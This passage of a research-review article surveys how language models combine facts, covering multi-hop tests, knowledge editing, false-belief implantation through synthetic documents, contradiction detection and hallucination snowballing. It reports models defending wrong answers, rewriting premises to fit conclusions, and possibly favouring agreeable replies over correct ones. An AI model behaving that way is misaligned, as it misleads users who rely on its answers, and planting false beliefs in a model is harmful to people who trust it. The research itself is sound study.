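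Zhang and Chen removed these influences by changing what the network had to predict. Without the noise, accuracy peaked at 93% and ended at 73%. When they also removed the push to memorise, accuracy did not improve further and ended at 58%, so neither influence is necessary for the decline. Accuracy stayed at 99 to 100% only when they also stopped training the network to predict any word of a two-hop sentence except the answer. Learning to predict those other words damages the second step, and Zhang and Chen don't know why.

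This result may not apply directly to chatbots. The networks had only 3.4 million weights, the sentences all followed one pattern, and training repeated the same sentences 3,000 times, whereas large models are trained on most of their text far fewer times. But ordinary text contains many sentences that combine facts without naming the bridge entity, so a similar effect could occur in large models. The experiment also suggests that testing a model only once, at the end of training, can be misleading, because a model that fails then may have been able to combine the same facts earlier.

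### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

The large models in these studies date from 2024 or before, and newer ones can do much more without written steps. An informal test in September 2026 compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them questions with several hops. Both were told to give the final answer immediately, without any reasoning. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, for 540 answers per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning for any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

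Four of the questions form a series. In the simplest, the model must name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after. This takes three steps: from the city to the inventor, from the surname to its number of letters, and from that number to the element. The other three questions replace the name "Belgrade" with increasingly long descriptions.

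| How the question identifies Belgrade | Steps | Astra | Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall from 62% to 20% is too large for that. Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, and it usually answered the rest of the question correctly when the question named Ulm. This looks like a failure to combine that fact with the rest of the question.

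The tester estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of them need fairly rare facts, and that Sol can manage two or three. The tester calls the study unsystematic, gives no error bars, and chose the published examples because they were instructive. The questions are also unlike anything a user would ask. Astra may not have gone through every step, although the tester thinks it did for most of the questions. The tester made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. Neither model solved a puzzle that required working out a cipher from one example and applying it to a new message.

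The test doesn't measure a compositionality gap because the tester doesn't report checking each fact separately. Sol's score of 30% on the simplest question could mean that it often fails to combine the steps, or that it doesn't reliably recall who the airport is named after.

The tester believes that Astra is a looped network and suspects that this explains its lead, since a second pass through the same layers would give it another chance to look up facts. According to the tester, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping. We can't tell which explanation is right from the models' answers alone, because the two models presumably differ in many other ways. The experiments with small networks make the tester's explanation plausible, but they also suggest that looping helps only if the network has been trained enough on combining facts. Testing Astra on Yang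 and colleagues' questions, after checking that it knows the single facts, would at least show whether it still does much worse with years than with countries.

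## Newly taught facts that the model can repeat but not use

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts, single or combined, Astra read during training. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model new facts. They can check beforehand that the model doesn't know a fact and choose the sentences that teach it. They can then test the model at every stage of training to find out when it can first repeat the fact and when, if ever, it can first use it.

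### Editing one fact and missing its consequences

Researchers first noticed the problem while editing models, which means changing single facts in a finished model without retraining it. They used to count an edit as a success if the model gave the new fact in several wordings and its answers about unrelated facts stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that this standard is too low, because one changed fact usually changes others. They call these other changes ripple effects.

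Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. RippleEdits, their benchmark of 5,000 edits, tests whether the model gets six kinds of related fact right:

1. Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling.
2. The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
3. The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe.
4. The edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson", Prince's full name.
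5. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
6. Prince's mother is still the same.

The three editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tried did poorly on most of these. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best scores.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured the problem with questions that require chaining two to four facts. In one example, they changed the creator of WALL-E to James Watt and the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. They then asked in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, so the answer should now be Beijing.

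They used only chains in which GPT-J knew every fact. Before any editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions, a compositionality gap of 59.5%. They then edited it with MEMIT, a method that changes feed-forward weights in several layers. The edited model stated 96.2% of the new facts correctly and knew every fact in 91.3% of the chains, but it answered only 7.0% of the questions. Even if all its correct answers came from those chains, the gap had grown to 92% (1 − 7.0/91.3). The scoring was also generous, because a question counted as answered if the model got any one of three wordings right.

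Part of the drop may come from shortcuts. If GPT-J linked WALL-E directly with Emeryville, where Pixar has its headquarters, it could answer the original question without recalling who created the film. Editing the fact about the creator would leave that link in place, and the model would still answer "Emeryville".

Newer methods have not removed the problem. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences, the first item on the list, as the most challenging kind. Published scores are also hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that RippleEdits scores cover only the edits that took hold. In that study's tests, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits did, depending on the model and method.

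Editing is also an unusual way for a model to learn, because the method's designers choose which layers to change. Ordinary training changes whichever weights help reduce the loss, so it is a better test of how a model comes to use a fact.

### The knowing-using gap

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on new facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on a small set of new texts. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer only about 4 to 6% of the questions about single facts.

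Each fact became one training question with its answer. The researchers then tested two ways of using the facts:

- In the chaining task, the model might learn that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asks which drug targets the proteins that the embryo expresses. This is a two-hop question with IGFBP3 as the bridge entity.
- In the intersection task, the model might learn that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone. As a distraction, it also learns that tinnitus is a side effect of acitretin. The test question asks which protein carries both drugs.

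Dai and colleagues call the difference between repeating and using facts the knowing-using gap. They measure it as a loss of accuracy and as a delay:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}} - A_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}}$$

$A_{\text{mem}}$ is the model's accuracy on the training questions at the end of training, and $A_{\text{gen}}$ is its accuracy on the test questions. $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the first epoch (pass through the training facts) at which the model can repeat the facts. $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the epoch that starts its first run of ten consecutive correct answers to the test question.

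After learning 1,000 biomedical facts at once, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 99.6% of the training questions and 12.4% of the chaining questions, so $\Delta A$ = 0.996 − 0.124 = 0.872. If recall errors are independent, the model recalls both facts for 99.2% of the chaining questions (0.996²), and the compositionality gap is 1 − 0.124/0.992 = 0.875.

To measure the delay between repeating facts and chaining them, the researchers took 100 questions and, for each one, taught a fresh copy of a model only the facts needed to answer it. When they trained only a small set of added weights, Qwen 2.5 1.5B could repeat the facts after 10.9 epochs on average and chain them after 16.9. This 6-epoch delay is an underestimate, because the average leaves out the two thirds of questions that the model still could not answer by the end. When they trained all the weights instead, the delay fell to 2.3 epochs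 and final accuracy on chaining rose from 33% to 59%. Two Llama models stayed at about 30% accuracy with either method.

Larger models did no better. With 100 facts or more, chaining accuracy stayed between about 8 and 18% for models of 1 to 8 billion weights.

In the terms used here, however, repeating the answer to a training question only shows that the model has encoded the fact. Each fact had a single training question, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can fail badly at recalling a fact it has seen in only one form. Some of the 87 points may therefore come from failed recall, and asking for each fact in new words would show how many. Failed recall probably isn't the main cause, since Balesni and colleagues taught each fact in 30 wordings and their models still couldn't combine two newly taught facts.

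Some of the questions are also underspecified. An embryo expresses thousands of proteins, and a model that retrieves a protein other than the intended one will not reach the answer, mecasermin.

The intersection task looks much easier, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 77.4% of its questions correctly. However, ALB is the answer to both the test question and the two training questions about carriers, so a model can answer correctly by ignoring propiolactone and repeating what it learned about acitretin. The distraction does little to prevent this because it is about a side effect, not a carrier. In the chaining task, by contrast, no training question about the embryo has mecasermin as its answer. A better intersection task would give each drug several carriers and have the drugs share only one.

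### Moving activations to another layer

To find out what goes wrong in the chaining task, Dai and colleagues developed a form of activation patching that they call self-patching. For the question about the embryo, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the question and save the activations at the word "embryo" at one layer, the source layer.
2. Run the model on the same question again. At another layer, the target layer, replace the activations at "embryo" with the saved ones.
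3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is now correct.
4. Repeat this for every combination of source and target layer. A model with 28 layers has 784 combinations, including 28 that change nothing because both layers are the same.

Biran and colleagues' back-patching moved activations only from later layers to earlier ones. Self-patching also moves them the other way.

The researchers ran the procedure at different points throughout training. Before a model could repeat the facts, patching did not help with any combination of layers. Around the time it could repeat them, some combinations began to produce the right answer to the chaining question. The researchers examined 43 cases in which Qwen 2.5 7B eventually learned to chain the facts. When the model could first repeat the facts, patching gave the right answer in 63% of these cases, compared with 5% without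 patching. Some combinations also worked in cases where the model never learned to chain the facts on its own.

Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores a new fact in layers that let the model repeat it, but that the fact does not reach the middle layers that combine facts. They call this knowledge-circuit misalignment. Further training does little to fix it because the training questions only require the model to repeat facts. Once the model gives each answer a high probability, training has almost no error left to correct.

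The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on the biomedical facts, in percent. "Patched" is the accuracy with the best combination of layers for each question.

| Model | Repeating | Chaining | Chaining, patched | Intersection | Intersection, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 77.4 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 87.4 | 97.5 |
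| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 79.5 | 92.1 |

Patching repaired 43% of Qwen 2.5 7B's chaining failures. On the academic facts, it raised the model's chaining accuracy from 6.8% to 31.0%.

### How much of the gain comes from searching

The patched figures, like those for back-patching, are upper bounds, because a question counts as repaired if any combination of layers gives the right answer. Researchers need the right answer to tell which combination worked, so nobody could use the procedure to answer a question whose answer isn't already known.

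To see how many repairs were accidental, Dai and colleagues inserted activations from an unrelated question, which raised Qwen 2.5 7B's chaining accuracy from 12.4% to 19.4%. But they inserted these activations only at the layer they came from, so each question got a few dozen attempts instead of several hundred. If a few dozen attempts repair 8% of the failures by accident, several hundred may repair many more. A fair control would try unrelated activations in every combination of layers.

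Accident is unlikely to explain all the successes. In about 500 cases where Qwen 2.5 7B had learned the facts but never chained them, patching at the starting entity gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 14% at a random token. Accidents might be more common at the starting entity, since the answer depends on it most, but the difference is large. When the researchers took the saved activations from the training question about the embryo instead of the chaining question, largely the same combinations of layers worked (the correlation was 0.80). This suggests that the useful information comes from the fact itself and not from the wording of the chaining question.

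The results still don't prove that the facts were merely in the wrong place. When the researchers copy activations from a late layer into a middle one, those activations pass through the layers in between a second time, as in a looped network. This extra computation may explain the improvement, but it can't be the whole explanation, because copying from early layers into middle ones also worked, and that skips layers. This result also counts against the idea that the necessary information always arrives too late.

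Dai and colleagues also tried a chain of thought, asking Qwen 2.5 7B to reason in two written steps. It answered 39.0% of the chaining questions correctly, which they describe as far below the 50.4% from patching. But the written reasoning is arguably the more impressive result, because the model got only one attempt per question and nobody had to pick the layers.

### Training two layers to agree

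If new facts end up in the wrong layers, a different training objective might move them. Dai and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss on the answer to a training question. $T$ is the set of tokens that name the starting entity, $h^{\text{mid}}$ the activations halfway through the network, and $h^{\text{late}}$ those three quarters of the way through. The added term is large when the two activations differ, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training treats the late activations as fixed and moves the middle ones towards them. The training data still contains only single facts.

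With $\lambda = 1$, chaining accuracy nearly doubled in two Qwen models, from 8.5 to 16.6% and from 9.6 to 18.7%. In two Llama models it rose by about a fifth, from 8.9 to 10.6% and from 13.2 to 15.7%. The models could still repeat about 98% of the facts. These gains are better evidence for the hypothesis than the patching, because the trained model answers new questions without any search. But the effect is small, since even the best of these models failed more than 80% of the questions.

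The pilot experiments on Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, fit the hypothesis less well. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised chaining accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. If the direction hardly matters, the benefit may come from two layers representing the entity in the same form, rather than from moving a fact out of storage. Zhang and colleagues' looped networks, which were good at combining facts, also kept an entity in a similar form at different depths. The choice of layers still matters, because making two late layers agree barely helped, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 left the model able to repeat only 26% of the facts.

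### What the model has read about the people involved

A new fact might also be hard to use because the model has never seen that fact, or any other fact about the same people, combined with another. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, with small models trained from scratch. Using Allen-Zhu and Li's method, they invented 100,000 people with biographies, and they gave each person a friend and an enemy so that they could ask questions such as the birthday of someone's friend. Every model read several versions of everyone's biography. For one group of people, most models also read statements that combined two facts.

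Without combined statements, a model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but about 1% of two-hop questions. With the best mixture of combined statements, two-hop accuracy rose to 76% for people in the exposed group but stayed at 1% for everyone else. Forgetting explains little of the low accuracy for the other people, because the same model still answered 82% of single-fact questions about them correctly.

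Two-hop accuracy stayed at 2% when the model saw only statements that named the friend, such as "Ann's friend Tom was born in May". Statements that left out the name, such as "Ann's friend was born in May", raised it to 54%.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts without written steps only if it has seen combinations during its original training. Their results support a narrower claim, because the training text had probably already stated the combinations that the test asked about. The 76% may therefore largely measure recall of combined facts that the model had read. They suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. The experiment also does not show which step fails for the other people, because both facts in the questions about them came from the unexposed group.

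Dai and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim. Qwen 2.5 7B chained 12% of the new facts without having seen them combined in fine-tuning, though it may have guessed a few of these answers. It had presumably seen many of the names, such as the protein IGFBP3, in its original training. This would fit Balesni and colleagues' finding that one familiar fact can be enough for chaining, as well as the importance of practice in the networks trained from scratch on symbolic facts.

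### Updates in the weights and updates in the prompt

The new facts discussed so far mostly filled gaps in what the models knew. In practice, an update often has to replace something the model has already learned, such as the name of a prime minister who has since left office. Feng, Chen and colleagues tested such updates in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), using 500 questions based on Wikidata as of September 2025. Each question requires four facts on average.

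They first asked each model about each fact ten times, and treated a fact as unknown if the correct answer was not the most frequent one. Then they supplied the unknown facts, either by fine-tuning or in the prompt, and let the model reason in writing. The table shows the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly with reasoning that agreed with every required fact. For the last column, the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 questions.

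| Model | No update | Fine-tuning | Facts in the prompt | Facts for 500 questions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5 | 4.8 | 83.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.3 | 10.4 | 77.7 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 | not tested | 70.8 | 70.8 |

Fine-tuning barely helped, even though the models could write out their reasoning. The scores don't show whether the models failed to learn the updates or learned them but failed to use them. Putting the facts in the prompt helped the Qwen models and GPT-4.1 mini a great deal, as Cohen and colleagues' results would suggest. But the Qwen models did much worse when they had to pick out the relevant facts from a long list. Surprisingly, Llama 3.2 11B gained nothing from correct facts in its prompt, though this may be due to a problem with the prompt's format rather than a general limit.

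Feng and colleagues describe all the supplied facts as conflicting with the model's knowledge. Their test doesn't establish this, since a model with no prior knowledge of the matter also fails it. Many of the facts were newer than the models' training data, so the results mix facts that replaced existing knowledge with facts that only added to it.

Supplying facts in the prompt about how to use functions from software libraries also didn't guarantee success in programming tasks. Qwen 3 8B scored 27.2% without these facts and 27.8% with them. OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned in line with all the required facts in 77.0% of the tasks, but it both did this and wrote a working program in only 40.6%.

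### How deeply an implanted fact takes hold

Multi-hop questions test only one way of using a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more. They implanted false facts in models and measured "belief depth", or whether a model treats an implanted fact like those it learned in its original training. They looked at three things: how far the model applies the fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether the fact produces activations similar to those for true statements.

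They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

- Prompting: instructions that assert the fact, using the most convincing of 20 versions.
- AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits the weights directly.
- Synthetic document finetuning: further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

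The researchers tested how widely the model applied a fact by asking it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that treats the higher temperature as correct should use it in all three tasks. Prompting and document training usually led the model to do so, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

To challenge the false fact, the researchers told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other side. In a smaller experiment with Qwen 3 32B, giving the trained model more time to think made almost no difference.

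The results depended heavily on how plausible the fact was. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems. But when shown a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model could identify the law as false. Such a model has learned when to repeat a claim but still has the knowledge that contradicts it.

Measurements inside the network were also mixed. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most facts implanted by prompting or by documents as true and the original facts as false. The researchers then trained stricter probes on implanted facts, with the false ones labelled as false, and tested them on facts they had not seen. These probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on invented events from after the model's original training and on three of five invented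 events from before it. Where they succeeded, they may have detected a trace of the invented documents' wording rather than disbelief, since those documents used more words of surprise than normal web pages.

One possible reason document training worked so much better here than fine-tuning did for Dai and colleagues is the amount of text, about 20 million tokens for a single false fact, compared with one short question and answer. Variety also matters. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more alike, the model answered direct questions about the fact just as well but applied it much less in related tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect on recall, the step before application, where models needed varied biographies to recall facts rather than only encode them.

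Part of the success may come from the model having read about the false fact's consequences in training, rather than working them out. The documents all derive from a long description of a world in which the fact is true, and that description includes some of its consequences. A model that applies the fact to bakery safety may have read a document about bakery safety. To rule this out, the researchers would have to remove every document that mentions a consequence they later test.

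Training on tens of thousands of documents for every new fact takes a lot of compute. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, based on Qwen 3 8B, to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. During training, each invented document followed the fact it was about. They tested the model on facts outside the training set. It acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

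Much of that increase may be a change in what the model says about its sources. In a smaller experiment by Sutradhar and Roger, the untrained model went along with the false fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. They also used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations. These words were prominent when the untrained model dealt with a false fact from the prompt, but in the trained model they were no more common for false facts than for true ones. Yet when a user insisted that reliable sources said the opposite, the trained model gave up the false fact more readily than models trained on thousands of documents about that one fact.

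## Noticing and resolving an apparent contradiction

Slocum and colleagues' model used a false law of gravity in one task and identified it as false in another, but it never had to compare the two answers. Resolving a contradiction starts with that comparison, so it differs from chaining facts. A question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas indicates which fact to look up first and what to do with the result. The statements "tequila tastes sweet" and "tequila contains no sugar" give no such guidance, and they conflict only under the unstated assumption that whatever tastes sweet contains sugar.

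To reconcile the two statements, a model has to recall both, notice that they seem to conflict, find the third claim, and then either reject it or separate two senses of "sweet". It also has to recognise when statements can't be reconciled. *Semantic Commit* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous conflicts, which background knowledge can resolve, from direct conflicts, in which the statements can't both be true under a normal interpretation.

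In the tequila conversation, ChatGPT's claims that tequila adds sweetness and that it is not a sweet drink are an ambiguous conflict. Its claims that tequila contains no sugar and that it has a relatively high sugar content are a direct conflict. The direct conflict also meets the stricter definition in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which requires that both claims concern the same quantity under the same conditions and that neither is withdrawn in the answer.

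### The tequila case in numbers

Let $S$ be the statement that tequila tastes sweet and $C$ the statement that it contains sugar. Suppose a model, asked in separate conversations, gives $S$ a probability of 0.8 and "if $S$, then $C$" a probability of 0.9. Read as a material conditional, the second statement is false only if tequila tastes sweet and contains no sugar. That combination therefore has a probability of 0.1, and it follows that

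$$P(C) \ge P(S \text{ and } C) = P(S) - P(S \text{ and not } C) = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$$

If the model also gives "tequila contains sugar" a probability of 0.05, its three answers are incoherent, because no single set of probabilities fits them all. If 0.9 is instead read as the probability of sugar given that tequila tastes sweet, the answers are still incoherent, because the probability that tequila contains sugar must then be at least 0.72.

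One repair is to lower the probability of "if $S$, then $C$", which can be at most 0.25 when $P(S)$ is 0.8 and $P(C)$ is 0.05. This gives correct answers about tequila but doesn't explain why tequila is an exception to a rule that works for orange juice and cola.

The other repair distinguishes two senses of "sweet". "Tequila has a sweet flavour note" keeps its probability of 0.8, while "tequila is sweet in the way sugary drinks are" gets, say, 0.05. The rule about sugar now applies only to the second statement. A material conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so the rule has a probability of at least 0.95, and the minimum probability that tequila contains sugar is at most 0.05. The model can keep the rule, and the distinction also covers other cases, such as a sugarless whisky that smells of vanilla.

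The model could also make the numbers coherent by lowering the probability that tequila tastes sweet to 0.15 or less, or by raising the probability of sugar to 0.7. ChatGPT's claim of a "relatively high sugar content" amounts to the second change, and it is false even though it makes the numbers coherent.

Researchers have tested newer models for this kind of coherence. The law of total probability requires that

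$$P(C) = P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)$$

*Latent Coherence* (2026) checked whether the judgments of seven frontier models obey this law when the models have to infer the hidden condition (here $S$) from context. The most and least coherent models differed by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent incoherence was specific to certain questions, was unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and was a sign that the judgments were wrong.

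Earlier models failed simpler checks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's estimates systematically broke the rule that $P(A) + P(B)$ equals $P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B)$. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) likewise concluded that the models of the time could not represent beliefs coherently. Such tests can show that a set of answers is inconsistent, but not which answer is wrong or whether the model would notice the inconsistency if it saw the answers together.

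### Noticing the conflict

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) put explicit contradictions into the premises of logic questions and counted an answer as correct if the model stopped at the contradiction. GPT-4o stopped in 56% of the questions and Google's small Gemma 3 4B in 44%. In the rest, they drew a conclusion from the contradictory premises. But stopping is this benchmark's own convention. A person who noticed a contradiction might reasonably continue with the other premises, so the models may have noticed some of the contradictions and continued anyway.

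Smaller models did much worse in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which covers 18 models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. Seven identified none of the contradictions, five identified fewer than 1%, and only two identified at least half. A Llama model with about 1 billion weights was 99.7 to 100% accurate on two kinds of question about what follows from a statement, and 0% accurate on two kinds that required it to detect a contradiction. A model that never answered "contradiction" would get the same scores, so the test can't distinguish a model that fails to detect the conflict from one that only fails to report it.

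Models also see contradictions where there are none. For example, the pair "At least one of these two sentences is false" and "The first sentence is false" looks like a paradox but is consistent if the first sentence is true and the second is false. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tested four models on consistent sets of statements that refer to one another's truth in this circular way. The models called these sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matching sets without the circularity. A model that calls more sets inconsistent will find more real contradictions, so a score on contradictions alone is a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes real conflicts from apparent ones.

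### Explaining how both statements can be true

In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) come closest to testing reconciliation directly. They gave models pairs of statements such as "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" and asked for an explanation that resolves the apparent contradiction. For example, Cassie's job might be to buy coffee for her colleagues.

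The pairs came from a collection in which 100 people had judged each pair. Chan and colleagues took the 275 pairs that people most often called contradictory, although never unanimously, and kept the 195 that their judge, the language model Gemma 4 31B, also considered contradictory. If $p$ and $h$ are the two statements, $e$ is the explanation and $J$ is the judge's verdict, an explanation succeeds if

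$$J(p + e,\ h) = \text{entailment} \quad \text{and} \quad J(p,\ e) \neq \text{contradiction}$$

To succeed, an explanation must not contradict the first statement, and the two together must make the second statement very likely. The table shows the percentage of successful explanations for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.1 | 62.6 |
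| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44.1 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 11.3 | 16.4 |

These scores may be too low, because the first condition requires an explanation to do more than reconcile the two statements. Let $p$ be "tasters call this tequila sweet" and $h$ be "this tequila contains no sugar". The explanation that the sweetness comes from aroma compounds shows how $p$ and $h$ can both be true. But it doesn't make $h$ likely, since a drink can have both sweet aromas and sugar. A strict judge would count this explanation as a failure unless it also mentioned that distillation leaves sugar behind.

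The judge is also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked 104 explanations themselves and agreed with each other on 79. The judge agreed with them on 82% of those 79.

Chan and colleagues found that an output twice as long had 44% lower odds of success, after controlling for the model and the share of people who called the pair contradictory. They describe this as evidence of overthinking, but a model may write more about pairs it finds hard, and that share is only a rough measure of difficulty. Turning thinking on raised the success rate of all 13 models, though sometimes only slightly.

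The experiment tests only the last part of reconciliation. The models were given both statements and told that they appeared to contradict each other, so they didn't have to recall anything or notice the contradiction. They also never had to decide that two statements couldn't be reconciled, and a made-up explanation counted as much as a true one.

No study appears to have directly tested the whole process. In such a test, a current model would have to recall two facts itself, notice that they seem to conflict, and judge whether they really do. The test would include both real and merely apparent contradictions. On the middle step, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) leaves to future work whether models notice contradictions internally but fail to mention them.

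### Defending an answer already given

ChatGPT had also already committed to an answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what happens after a model starts with a wrong answer. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether certain numbers are prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities, with 500 questions of each kind. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "yes" or "no" before showing any working, and then justified that answer.

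GPT-4, for example, answered that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but that product is 10,731. When asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it answered no. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims in this way, and GPT-4 87%.

The researchers call this snowballing. A network can't reliably test whether a large number is prime in a single pass through its layers, so its first word is partly a guess. If that word is "no", a false factorisation fits it better than a correction does. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same effect in terms of associations, with a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the text strengthening the link to further false statements.

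The figures of 67% and 87% may overstate how often the models recognised their mistakes. The correct answer to nearly every follow-up question was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would seem to recognise its mistakes even if it didn't. The same models often wrongly answered "yes" to questions about senators and flights, which makes this explanation less likely. Including some true claims among the follow-up questions would settle whether it is correct.

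Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, found that models contradict themselves even when they haven't started from an error. They had models write short descriptions of people and things, then generate a second version of each sentence from the same preceding text. The second version contradicted the first for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7% of GPT-4's. For example, ChatGPT gave 1955 and then 1960 as the birth year of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, who was born in 1957.

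In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both statements were false. We would expect this from a model that guesses anew each time rather than one with two known facts to reconcile, so most of these contradictions point to facts that the model didn't have or couldn't recall. Even so, ChatGPT identified 83% of the contradictory pairs when the researchers showed it pairs of statements and asked whether they contradicted each other. The researchers then had it delete the conflicting details, which removed most of the contradictions without reconciling the statements.

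These models are several generations old, but later ones also had trouble correcting their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) put the same error in either an outside message or the model's own answer. Models corrected the error less often when it was in their own answer, and the benchmark calls this shortfall a blind spot. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89.3%. "Wait" contains no information about the error, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct most of these mistakes.

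Models can also misstate a premise to fit a conclusion. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports an experiment that steered small models towards a particular answer before they wrote out their reasoning. In one puzzle, Mya finished below Ada in a golf tournament, Mel finished above Ada, and the question was whether Ada could have finished first. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered no. Steered towards yes, it wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada could have won. The reasoning was valid apart from the reversed premise. The example shows that commitment to an answer can distort the reasoning, but because the researchers caused that commitment, it doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

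Examples from unsteered models look similar. In one from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was asked about an award. It first suggested "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure". *TuringSpace* (2026) examined open models that solve visual puzzles on a screen after long reasoning. When a model started with a wrong belief about the puzzle, it switched to the correct one in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. These puzzles depend on reading a picture correctly, so the rate may be different for facts that a model has learned from text.

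### Three causes of the tequila answers

When ChatGPT defended its claim about sugar, it may have been unable to reconcile the statements. It may instead have been able to, but the sentence it had already written made a defence more probable than a retraction. Or training on human preferences may have rewarded agreeable replies over correct ones. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this last possibility, in which seeking agreement can be the rational policy for a model that can't distinguish honesty from a user's agreement.

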